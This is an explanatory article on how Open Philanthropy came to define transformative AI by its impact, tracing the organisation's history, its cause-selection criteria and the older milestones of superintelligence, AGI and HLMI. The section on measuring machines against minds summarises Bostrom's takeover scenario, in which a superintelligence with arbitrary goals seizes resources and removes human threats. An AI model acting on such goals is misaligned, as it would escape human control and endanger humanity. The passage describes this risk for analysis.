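# How Open Philanthropy came to define transformative AI by its impact

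## Open Philanthropy and how it chose causes

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco, gave the term this meaning in May 2016, as it prepared to make the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities. The definition is based on the size of the effect on the world and leaves open what kind of machine produces it, whereas older milestones for AI mostly compared machines with human minds. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its whole AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI" in its *AI Program Update* (2025).

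### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which recommends charities with strong evidence behind them. By GiveWell's account, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and made GiveWell a full-time project. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, came to them for advice. The couple were setting up a foundation, Good Ventures, and wanted to know how to give away a very large sum well. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, that meeting led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project that could look into any cause anywhere, including causes without the kind of evidence GiveWell asks of a charity.

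In August 2014, Karnofsky (2014) announced GiveWell Labs' new name in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*. The project remained part of GiveWell until 1 June 2017, and Karnofsky (2017) gave the reasons for the separation in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*. The two groups used different criteria, and GiveWell's reputation for giving backed by extensive evidence had led some people to misunderstand what Open Philanthropy was looking for. Open Philanthropy also did "significantly more debatable work", and he did not want that work to affect how people saw GiveWell.

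The new organization was a limited liability company whose staff recommended grants, which Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund then paid. Most of the money belonged to Tuna and Moskovitz, so "funder", the usual word for Open Philanthropy, is slightly imprecise.

Open Philanthropy dropped "Project" from its name in late 2019. On 18 November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that the new name reflected its aim of advising many donors rather than mainly one couple. Good Ventures is still its largest donor. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Giving to technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. AI is one of more than a dozen causes, and the organisation still supports GiveWell's recommendations.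 On 30 November 2026, Reid (2026) announced a sum for global health far larger than those AI figures in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its chief executive, then its co-chief executive. In 2016 every grant recommendation formally needed his approval and Tuna's. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, credited him with doing more than anyone else to establish the organisation's culture and "institutional views", and with leading it to put much more weight on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* says the organisation has no institutional view on AI, because programme staff and grantees often disagree. Both statements can be true, because colleagues who accepted Karnofsky's vocabulary and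 his case for working on the problem could still differ widely over when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. He left in April 2024. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, he now works at the AI developer Anthropic, on the policy that sets out how the company prepares for more capable models.

The main funders also have money in the industry. The New York Times reported on 19 November 2026 that Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and that observers expected his stake to be worth billions when the company went public (reposted by Jacobine, 2026, as *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety. The stake may matter to the recent disputes, but it could not have influenced the wording of Karnofsky's 2016 definition because Anthropic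 did not exist then.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Most donors pick a cause because of a personal connection to it, then work hard to find good charities within it. The founders of GiveWell Labs thought more of that effort should go into choosing the cause. In Open Philanthropy's 2012 post *Strategic Cause Selection*, they guessed that the choice of cause explains most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do, even though philanthropists ask the fewest critical questions about that choice.

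The staff settled on three criteria for comparing causes as different as prison reform and pandemics. Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection* defines them roughly as follows. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, or how much good a major breakthrough would do. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others, especially other large philanthropists. It matters because the first million dollars spent in a field usually does more good than the hundredth million. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress. The staff use all three as proxies for their real goal, good done per dollar, which they can rarely measure directly when comparing whole fields.

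The organisation's favourite example is lead poisoning, an easy cause to choose because it does well on all three criteria. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) used it to explain the framework to economists, and Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* page uses it again. That page puts deaths from lead at over 1.5 million a year, though the November 2025 announcement had put them at around 1 million, so such figures are rough. Philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on the problem. There was also evidence that action works. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the authorities stepped in, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

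AI was a harder case because it looked important and neglected, but its tractability looked doubtful. Coefficient Giving now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability, reasoning that nobody can predict very well which problems will be soluble in five years. That shift favours causes like AI.

### Hits-based giving

The criteria don't specify how much risk of failure a funder should accept. In April 2016, a month before the posts on transformative AI, Karnofsky (2016) argued in *Hits-based giving* that philanthropy may resemble venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund work with a more than 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough.

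Expected value is the sum of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky's example compares two grants of $1 million. The first will certainly prevent 500 early deaths. The second has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since a tenth of 5,000 is 500, the two grants have the same expected value. If the second could prevent 6,000 deaths instead, it would be the better grant by this measure, even though it would probably achieve nothing.

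Karnofsky's leading historical case is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research in poor countries, which led to the Green Revolution, a jump in crop yields that by common estimates saved around a billion people from starvation. One such success could make up for a very large number of failures. Karnofsky admitted in a footnote that survivorship bias might affect his argument, since people remember the Green Revolution and forget the grants that failed. He replied that the pool of prominent philanthropists is small, so his examples do not come from a huge space of possibilities. That partly answers the concern, but it does not show how many projects failed for each success, and the case for hits depends on that ratio. Coefficient Giving's own record includes both successes and failures. Its funding for gene drives, a genetic technique against malaria-carrying mosquitoes,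 has advanced the science but has not yet saved any lives.

Karnofsky concluded that a funder in search of hits should not demand strong evidence in advance, because other funders usually already support ideas that have it. For a similar reason, it should not defer to experts, though it should know what they think and worry if none of them agree with it. He thought such a funder would often look overconfident and underinformed, and would run a real risk of being both. He acknowledged that he and many of his staff belonged to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that friendships there could make it hard to judge a grant on its merits. He chose to accept that risk, using disclosure and a deliberate search for opposing views as safeguards, because recusal would have excluded the people whose judgement he valued most.

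AI shows how these rules can favour an unlikely problem. Suppose a funder can work on a problem that certainly exists or on one with a one-in-ten chance of arising within twenty years. If money goes equally far on both, the second is the better choice if it is more than ten times as important. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He judged that the stakes were high enough to outweigh such a discount when compared with those of the American policy issues the organisation had looked at, but he gave no figure for how much higher they were. Someone who thinks the probability is a hundredth of his, or the harm much smaller, can run the same calculation and fund something else.

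When a bet's possible payoff is huge, a modest error in its guessed probability changes whether the bet seems worth making. The organisation has become more explicit about this problem. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the 2016 post, says the staff's models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and accepts that this is sometimes a practical reason to prefer the safer option.

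### What a milestone is for

A forecast of AI progress has to name a specific event. If one forecaster expects "advanced AI" in 2035 and another in 2080, they may disagree about the future, or they may expect the same future but use the phrase for different events in it, and nobody can tell which until they say what event they mean. Each can then estimate the probability that it happens by a given year, and others can check the forecast when that year arrives.

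Funders need a clearly defined event at least as much as forecasters do. Karnofsky wrote that even if transformative AI had a negligible chance of arriving in the next twenty years, he would still have wanted AI risk as a focus area, but would not have ranked it so highly in 2016. Forecasting when a defined event would happen therefore helped determine how much senior staff time the cause received, and staff time was scarcer than money that year. Individual grants need clear definitions too. Grant investigators at Coefficient Giving forecast the odds of success and track how those forecasts turn out, and they decline a project if they are unsure what success would look like.

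A capability-based definition of transformative AI specifies what a system can do, regardless of the consequences, while an impact-based definition specifies how the system changes the world, regardless of how it works inside.

A government offering a prize for a malaria vaccine could test for capability, by paying the first laboratory whose vaccine prevents three quarters of cases in a clinical trial, or for impact, by paying once a vaccine has halved the country's malaria deaths. A superb vaccine that needs deep-freeze storage might pass the trial but go unused, while a mediocre one that is cheap and easy to ship might halve deaths without ever reaching 75% in a trial. The trial produces results early and under controlled conditions. The death count is what the government cares about, but it comes in years later, and by then bed nets or a run of dry summers may have caused part of the decline.

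Neither test is right in every case, and grantmakers often use something like both. In its work on lead, Coefficient Giving aims to lower the amount of lead in people's blood. Data on blood lead levels lag behind changes in policy, so its staff often decide on grants by intermediate measures such as the amount of lead in spices or paint.

An AI milestone can be defined by capability, such as "a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can", or by impact, as in Open Philanthropy's comparison with the industrial revolution. People easily mix the two. The organisation's list of key writings describes transformative AI as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence and dramatically alter the course of civilisation, which combines a capability with an impact. Even a definition based only on impact can be misunderstood if readers misjudge the scale. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What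 Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who read the 2016 wording misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" and expected something far smaller.

### People and documents

Besides Karnofsky, three members of staff did most to develop the idea. Luke Muehlhauser joined in 2015 after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He now leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI governance and international policy, according to its profile *Luke Muehlhauser*. Ajeya Cotra wrote Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast of transformative AI. She led its technical AI safety programme in 2024 and has since moved to METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, according to METR's profile *Ajeya Cotra*. Tom Davidson wrote Open Philanthropy's reports on AI and explosive economic growth. He is now a senior research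 fellow at Forethought, a research organisation, according to its profile *Tom Davidson*.

The main documents from Open Philanthropy and its staff, in order of date, are:

- 2015: Open Philanthropy, *Cause Report: Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*
- 6 May 2016: Karnofsky, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*
- May 2016: Karnofsky, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*
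- 1 June 2019: Muehlhauser, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*
- 2020: Cotra, *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*
- June 2021: Davidson, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*
- 2021: Karnofsky, the "Most important century" series
- 2023: Davidson, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*
- 15 October 2025: Open Philanthropy, *AI Program Update: Navigating Transformative AI*

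## Milestones defined by machine intelligence

Through 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff described advanced AI by comparing machines with people, using terms mostly borrowed from others. The main ones were superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), all milestones based on capability rather than impact.

### Superintelligence, AGI and HLMI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), long before his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the word for an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people in almost every field, including science, wisdom and social skill. Such an intellect might run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they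 don't count because they are not intellects and are worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. The definition has little to do with impact, since it excludes the scientific community even though science has changed the world enormously.

To estimate when superintelligence might arrive, Bostrom multiplied the brain's 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which gave an upper limit of roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec, extrapolating from the retina, had estimated 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between about 2015 and 2024. Bostrom knew that superintelligence would also need the right software, but the brain gave him a fixed standard for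 measuring progress, which is part of the appeal of any milestone that refers to human minds.

AGI began as a name for a research goal. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls asking friends to suggest a book title because he thought his first idea, "Real AI", was too controversial. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out in 2005. Some years later, Goertzel learned that the researcher Mark Gubrud had used the phrase before him. In a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security, Gubrud applied it to systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could take over essentially any industrial or military work requiring human intelligence. People now commonly use AGI to mean a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, but they disagree about how well it must do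 those tasks.

Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for a survey of experts that they ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined it as AI that can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They wanted a definition that referred to behaviour, because it is unclear what intelligence is or whether a single scale can measure it. They avoided "human-level" because the phrase is elusive and provokes resistance. They coined a new term because existing ones, including AGI, would have associated the survey with particular groups or opinions. They also quote Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest".

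### The case for measuring machines against minds

One advantage of these milestones is that a developer could, in principle, test for them before releasing a system. HLMI depends on what a machine can do, so a laboratory could give the machine work from various professions and compare the results with a typical worker's. Müller and Bostrom thought that a machine meeting their definition would very likely also pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Nobody can confirm a milestone defined by impact until people have put the system to use, so it is not much help as a warning if releasing the wrong system could be irreversible.

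Researchers can also ask experts when a machine will reach such a milestone. Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 replies. They asked by what year respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist, assuming that no major disruption held back science. They also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The medians were:

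| Group | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
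| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

On average, respondents put the probability of a bad or extremely bad long-run outcome for humanity at 31%. Müller and Bostrom thought this was reason enough to study the risks, though they stressed that they aimed to gauge opinion and that readers should not treat the dates as well-founded predictions.

According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, while the largest group came from the AGI conferences and had been the keenest to reply. This imbalance matters less for the date of HLMI, where the most cited authors gave a 50% date only ten years later than the AGI group did, than for superintelligence, where the most cited authors gave a probability of 50% and the AGI group gave 90%. Some sceptics also refused to take part, and the philosopher Hubert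 Dreyfus called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, which gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later but were too few to settle much. Muehlhauser, before he joined Open Philanthropy, suspected that sampling bias made such surveys of little use, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 guide to Bostrom's book.

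Müller and Bostrom wished afterwards that they had specified whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. Later surveys kept the name HLMI but defined it differently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) required machines to be better and more cost-effective than humans at all tasks. Without the cost condition, a machine that did every job for a million dollars an hour would qualify as HLMI but change very little. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reports a survey from late 2019 that defined HLMI as the ability to do every or almost every task that humans can do now. Respondents gave a 50% chance by 2060. Because they were dating a harder achievement than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, whose date was 2040, the later date doesn't mean that experts had become 20 years more pessimistic.

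Bostrom's main worry provides the best argument for these milestones. Karnofsky's team quoted his reasoning at length in an August 2015 report on AI risk. The first superintelligence might gain such an advantage that it could shape the future on its own. High intelligence does not guarantee good values, so its goal could be something as arbitrary as calculating the digits of pi. Almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire resources and remove threats. People depend on resources and can be threats, so humanity could quickly become extinct. The summary on the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* page compares us to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves.

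Every step relies on the machine being capable across many domains, so a chess program can't seize resources however well it plays. A machine with superhuman skill in planning, persuasion and hacking might be able to. It could have those skills before it had added anything to economic output, so anyone worried about this scenario has good reason to watch the machine's abilities first.

### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

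Karnofsky had known these ideas since 2007. On GiveWell's blog in 2010, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think donors should support the Singularity Institute, the small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave his full reasons in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

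He followed the Institute's vocabulary and used "AGI" to mean a computer "vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way", which is closer to Bostrom's superintelligence than to a machine that merely matches people. As he understood the Institute's case, an AGI would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and would act to get the highest score. In this view, nobody could stop it, so the function had to suit human beings from the start, and researchers needed a theory of how to make an AGI "Friendly" before anyone built one.

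Karnofsky thought this plan would probably end in disaster. He put the chance above 90% even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the AGI was Friendly, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also accused the Institute of neglecting the difference between agents and tools. An agent works out which action would score best and carries it out, while a tool makes the same calculation but shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with routes. He expected AGI to work as a tool by default, since practically all software did.

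His third objection was about the milestone. Computers were already far better than humans in some relevant ways, and the list kept growing. The Institute's scenario required a sudden jump to a machine that was better at everything, which he thought unlikely. Specialised tools well short of AGI might come first and change the world so much that any earlier theory of Friendliness would be useless. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. So in 2012 he treated the possibility that narrow AI would transform the world as a reason to doubt research on AGI.

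### How he changed his mind

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the risk was real. He described the change a year later in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that every important subject has its experts, and that if computer scientists did not endorse the Institute's arguments, they must have strong counterarguments. His best guess was that these concerned tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He got the sense that their colleagues mostly took no interest in the risks or feared looking unserious, and did not have concrete reasons to dismiss the risks.

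The reception of *Superintelligence* surprised Karnofsky even more. He had skimmed the book before publication, found its message very similar to the Institute's, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. It attracted a great deal of positive attention. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that getting an AI's objectives to match human values was a problem. Karnofsky found the critics unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher using his distinction between tools and agents. He had also learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, the methods behind much of the recent progress. They seemed likely to produce systems whose workings are hard to inspect, and reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools. He concluded that no established field had expertise on AI risk, so experts' silence was much weaker evidence than he had thought.

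In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Many people with relevant expertise then signed an open letter calling for research on the risks of AI, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for that research. In March, Open Philanthropy called the conference a "major update" and made AI risk a priority, though it ranked the cause behind biosecurity and was unsure how much room Musk's money left for other funders. By September AI had joined biosecurity among its top priorities, according to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015).

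In his account of these years, Karnofsky explains why he came to take the risk seriously, but not why he chose his milestone. He mentions only in passing that he significantly changed his mind during 2015 about how soon to expect transformative AI. He also recalls accepting in 2007 that AI could be "extremely transformative for society". But he wrote those words in 2016, after adopting the new term, so they are weak evidence of how he would have put it nine years earlier.

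### The 2015 cause report

The 2015 documents describe AI in terms of its capabilities. Karnofsky's team opened the August report with the possibility that people would develop systems this century that could perform "many or even all" of the cognitive tasks humans perform. Open Philanthropy's page on its $1,186,000 grant to the Future of Life Institute that year refers to systems that match "human-level performance" at a wide range of cognitive tasks, although Müller and Bostrom had deliberately avoided the term "human-level".

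The August report adopted HLMI by name, with Müller and Bostrom's definition. It noted that many respondents to the survey had given a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years. The report described these judgements as unvetted and of uncertain weight, but took them as a sign that very powerful AI might exist relatively soon. This supported the case for starting early, since the report otherwise guessed that the largest risks were at least a couple of decades away. It adopted HLMI in a single sentence and did not compare it with alternatives, so its choice does not show that HLMI was considered the best milestone.

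The phrase "many or even all" already covers systems that fall short of full generality. In a list of uncertainties about the risks, the authors also imagined a narrower AI that analyses scientific papers and proposes experiments but has no ability in strategic planning, social influence or cybersecurity. They wrote that such AI might change the world significantly before anyone developed fully general AI, and that the risks might look quite different by then.

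A milestone defined by general intelligence can come long after AI has begun to transform society. Suppose that an AI that can only do research arrives in 2030 and makes medicine, energy and weapons advance several times faster, and that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives in 2050. A 2015 forecast that HLMI was 35 years away would be exactly right, but a funder who planned around it would be 20 years late for the changes that began in 2030, and might spend those years preparing for risks that the research AI had already altered.

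Someone who cares mainly about loss of control can accept all this and still use general intelligence as the milestone. Karnofsky's team raised the point about narrower AI while explaining that losing control would seem to require an AI of extremely broad scope. An AI that could only propose experiments would probably not escape human control. But the staff also thought that the use of AI for war or social control might be as important as loss of control, and they wanted safety research to be well under way before the arrival of advanced AI, which they explicitly said included advanced narrow AI. General intelligence was therefore too late a milestone for planning such a broad programme.

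The passage closely resembles Karnofsky's third objection of 2012, but the texts only partly support the idea that this objection led directly to the 2016 definition. A footnote in the 2015 report cites his second objection for the related point that tools might arrive before agents, but the authors gave no source for the point about narrower AI. They also did not conclude that they needed a new milestone, since the same list of uncertainties still refers to HLMI. Nine months later, Karnofsky was instead giving odds on transformative AI, a milestone that a narrow system could reach.

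## The 2016 definition by consequences

On 6 May 2016, in a post meant as background to the coming year's grants, Karnofsky gave a short definition of transformative AI and a longer one that lists what would count. People usually quote the short one, which is only about consequences. The longer one includes a test of what machines can do and what they cost, and Karnofsky relied on it for the comparisons and predictions in the rest of the post.

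### The comparison with two revolutions

Under Definition #1, AI is transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky arrived at this definition by asking what the most significant developments in history were, and whether progress in a given cause could compare with them. He thought the answer was no for most causes, but he saw a serious possibility for AI. He picked these two revolutions because he believed they had changed the nature of civilisation fundamentally and permanently. In a footnote on Open Philanthropy's original page, he called this view relatively uncontroversial among people who have studied the matter. He named no historians there, but said he might later write about the literature behind the view.

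Definition #1 sets a very high bar. The agricultural revolution turned hunter-gatherers into members of large, settled societies, and the industrial revolution began the self-sustaining growth that continues today. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) argues that electricity and the internal combustion engine affected daily life but did not by themselves change civilisation as much as those revolutions did. On this view, an AI that mattered only as much as electricity would not meet the definition. In his companion post that month, Karnofsky accepted that many AI developments below this bar could be very important, though he thought most of the cause's importance came from the possibility of transformative AI.

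The definition specifies the size of the change and little else. AI must trigger the transition but need not be its only cause. Karnofsky didn't say how fast the transition must happen, and of his two examples, agriculture took millennia to spread and industry took centuries. The change could be good or bad. He didn't say how to measure whether a new transition was "comparable", which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider a weakness. Karnofsky admitted that Definition #1 left a great deal of room for judgement, which is why he added a second.

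He had two main routes in mind. AI might outperform people in a wide range of jobs and so transform the economy. Or it might contribute so much to science or engineering, perhaps in a single field, that some other transformative technology arrived much sooner than expected. He noted that both past revolutions seem to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, which people developed by applying their intelligence. If so, machines that can do some of the same thinking could plausibly start another.

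### The three alternatives of Definition #2

AI satisfies Definition #2 if it fits at least one of three descriptions, which concern research, jobs and technologies based on AI.

To pass the research test, AI systems must be able, without human help, to do everything that human scientists need to do to develop some other technology. That technology must eventually be "widely credited" as the most significant driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions. The systems don't have to work alone in practice, and Karnofsky thought they might make faster progress alongside human scientists. He required the ability to work unaided to clearly distinguish these systems from the AI of 2016.

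This test depends on both what an AI can do and what happens later. Suppose that in 2040 an AI can do all the research needed to make clean energy extremely cheap, which Karnofsky listed as a potentially transformative development. New power plants spread during the 2050s, and by 2090 most historians agree that cheap energy remade civilisation. The AI passes the test, but an observer in 2040 could have confirmed only that it was very good at energy research. Historians might also never agree. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson admitted that nobody knows precisely how or why even the Industrial Revolution arose.

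AI passes the jobs test if it can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or that earned more than half of the world's wages. It must be able to do them unaided, for roughly what it would cost to employ people.

An AI system can meet one of the two thresholds without meeting the other. In a world of 100 workers, for example, 60 farm workers might earn $5,000 a year each and 40 office workers $50,000 each. Total wages would be 60 × $5,000 + 40 × $50,000 = $2.3 million. Robots that could do all the farm work and nothing else would meet the jobs threshold, although farm workers earn only 13% of the wages. Software that could do 24 of the office jobs would meet the wages threshold, because those jobs pay $1.2 million, or 52% of the total. An AI without a body could therefore satisfy Definition #2 if it could do enough well-paid work.

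Karnofsky tied the test to the tasks of 2016, which keeps the standard fixed. In 1700 most people worked on the land. Machines have since taken over much of that work, and people have found other jobs. If the test referred to whatever jobs people held at the time, each wave of automation would make it harder to pass. Because the list of tasks is fixed, AI could also pass without causing mass unemployment, as long as people moved into new kinds of work.

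AI can satisfy Definition #2, the jobs test, through its abilities alone, whether or not it has any effect on the world. Karnofsky expected that such abilities would probably be enough to transform the economy. He also expected that AI with such broad skills would far surpass people in some fields and so would probably pass one of the other tests. But AI would still satisfy Definition #2 if these predictions turned out to be wrong.

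Under the test for technologies based on AI, surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI technology counts if it becomes advanced enough to be the most significant driver of a transition on the same scale. Karnofsky set no minimum ability, so only the technology's effect can show that it was advanced enough. In the research test, AI instead speeds up work on another technology, such as a new source of energy, and that technology changes the world.

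Karnofsky's team had raised similar concerns in the 2015 report on AI risk, though neither text says that these led to this part of the definition. The team wrote that governments might use machine learning to analyse vast amounts of surveillance data, and that an AI system managing a country's military strategy could destabilise nuclear deterrence. They drew on conversations with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and now Anthropic's chief executive. He suggested that the military danger might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI.

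| Test | What the AI must be able to do | What must happen in the world | When observers could tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | All the necessary work of human scientists on another technology, unaided | That technology becomes widely credited as the main driver of the transition | After the transition |
| Jobs | The tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016, or over half of wages, at about the cost of human workers | Nothing | Once someone has tested the system and its costs |
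| Technology based on AI | No stated minimum | The technology becomes the main driver of the transition | After the transition |

The impact-based definition therefore combined effects and capabilities from the start. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on the term, transformative AI refers to the effects of AI, while AGI and superintelligence refer to specific capabilities. But the entry also quotes all of Definition #2, including the jobs test, which requires no effects.

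Karnofsky wanted the longer definition to help people judge, at some future date, whether transformative AI had arrived. The jobs test does this best, because nobody could apply the other two until after the transition. But the jobs test alone would have excluded most of the narrow systems he wanted to include, so he had some reason to keep the other two despite that delay.

### How AI can meet one definition and not the other

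Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. He gave no cases, but it is easy to construct them.

Suppose a company develops robots and software that can do 60% of the jobs of 2016 for about the same cost as human workers. Governments fear unemployment and allow the machines into only a few industries, so the economy changes little. The machines pass the jobs test and so satisfy Definition #2, but they don't satisfy Definition #1 because no transition has taken place. Even without legal restrictions, large effects might not come until the machines became cheaper or added greatly to the supply of labour, because an employer saves nothing by replacing a worker with a machine that costs the same.

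The research test leaves a smaller gap because, read literally, it requires only that AI be capable of developing the crucial technology, not that it actually do so. If human scientists developed the technology first, an AI that could have done the same work might satisfy Definition #2 without having changed anything. Karnofsky probably did not intend this, since he expected such systems to speed up research dramatically.

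The opposite case would be an AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, but needs people to run the experiments and interpret surprising results. If it sped up science so much that new medicines, materials and sources of energy transformed civilisation within a few decades, it would satisfy Definition #1 because it set off the transition. It would fail the research test because it could not do the work unaided, and the jobs test because it could do only a small part of the world's work. It would also fail the test for technologies based on AI, because the medicines, materials and sources of energy were what directly changed the world.

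This imaginary AI is very close to an example Karnofsky gave to show how a system with limited abilities could be transformative. He imagined that such AI might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, or technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He didn't say who would run the experiments. If running them is one of the "necessary functions" of a scientist, his example satisfies Definition #1 but might fail Definition #2. If it is a job for technicians, the example can satisfy both.

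A transition could also satisfy only Definition #1 if AI set it off together with equally important causes, such as a war and a breakthrough in biology. Both outcome tests in Definition #2 require one technology to be the most significant driver, and this transition wouldn't have one.

Karnofsky thought that anything satisfying Definition #2 would "quite likely" satisfy Definition #1. For the jobs test, this depends on how quickly and widely people would adopt the machines. This matters because his forecast that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years used Definition #2. A reader who believes that laws, habits and costs can delay automation for a long time could accept the forecast but doubt that a new industrial revolution was nearly as likely.

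### A less restrictive term

Karnofsky called his term less restrictive, "for the most part", than superintelligence, AGI or HLMI. He reasoned that any AI that met one of the older definitions would probably pass the jobs test, and that any AI that passed the jobs test would probably satisfy Definition #1. Either step could fail. If each held independently in 90% of cases, both would hold in about 81%.

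In a footnote to the post, Karnofsky acknowledged that a superintelligence, an AGI or an HLMI might not meet Definition #2 if it cost much more than employing people. He considered this a minor discrepancy, since computing has generally become cheaper fairly quickly. An expensive system could also still meet one of the other two definitions. For example, a superintelligence that cost billions of dollars a year to run would be too expensive to replace bus drivers, but it might develop a technology that transformed the world.

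AI can be transformative without meeting any of the older definitions, because its impact might come from a few fields in which it outperforms people. Karnofsky's first example was AI that speeds up science as a whole, and his second was AI that speeds up progress in a few highly important areas of science but has limited ability elsewhere. His third was a dramatic leap in surveillance, which might happen if AI greatly reduced the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data.

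He was less sure about surveillance and said that whether it counted would depend on how it played out. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give a reason for this caution. They think anyone with enough money can already carry out widespread surveillance, and that it could irreversibly change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent. But they say this depends more on politics than on technology, and that the effects would still fall far short of those of the two revolutions.

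The same machine can therefore pass an outcome test in one future and fail it in another. Suppose that in one future, courts everywhere limit what the police can do with a new surveillance system. In another, several large states use the same system to end organised opposition permanently, and their form of government spreads to most of the world. The system might count as transformative AI in the second future, but could not in the first. By contrast, a machine that met the definition of HLMI would meet it in both.

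The term is therefore looser than "AGI" about abilities but stricter about consequences. An AGI that researchers tested for a week and then shut down permanently would not satisfy Definition #1. Karnofsky's phrase "for the most part" allows for such cases, because he claimed only that the older kinds of AI would be likely to satisfy his definitions.

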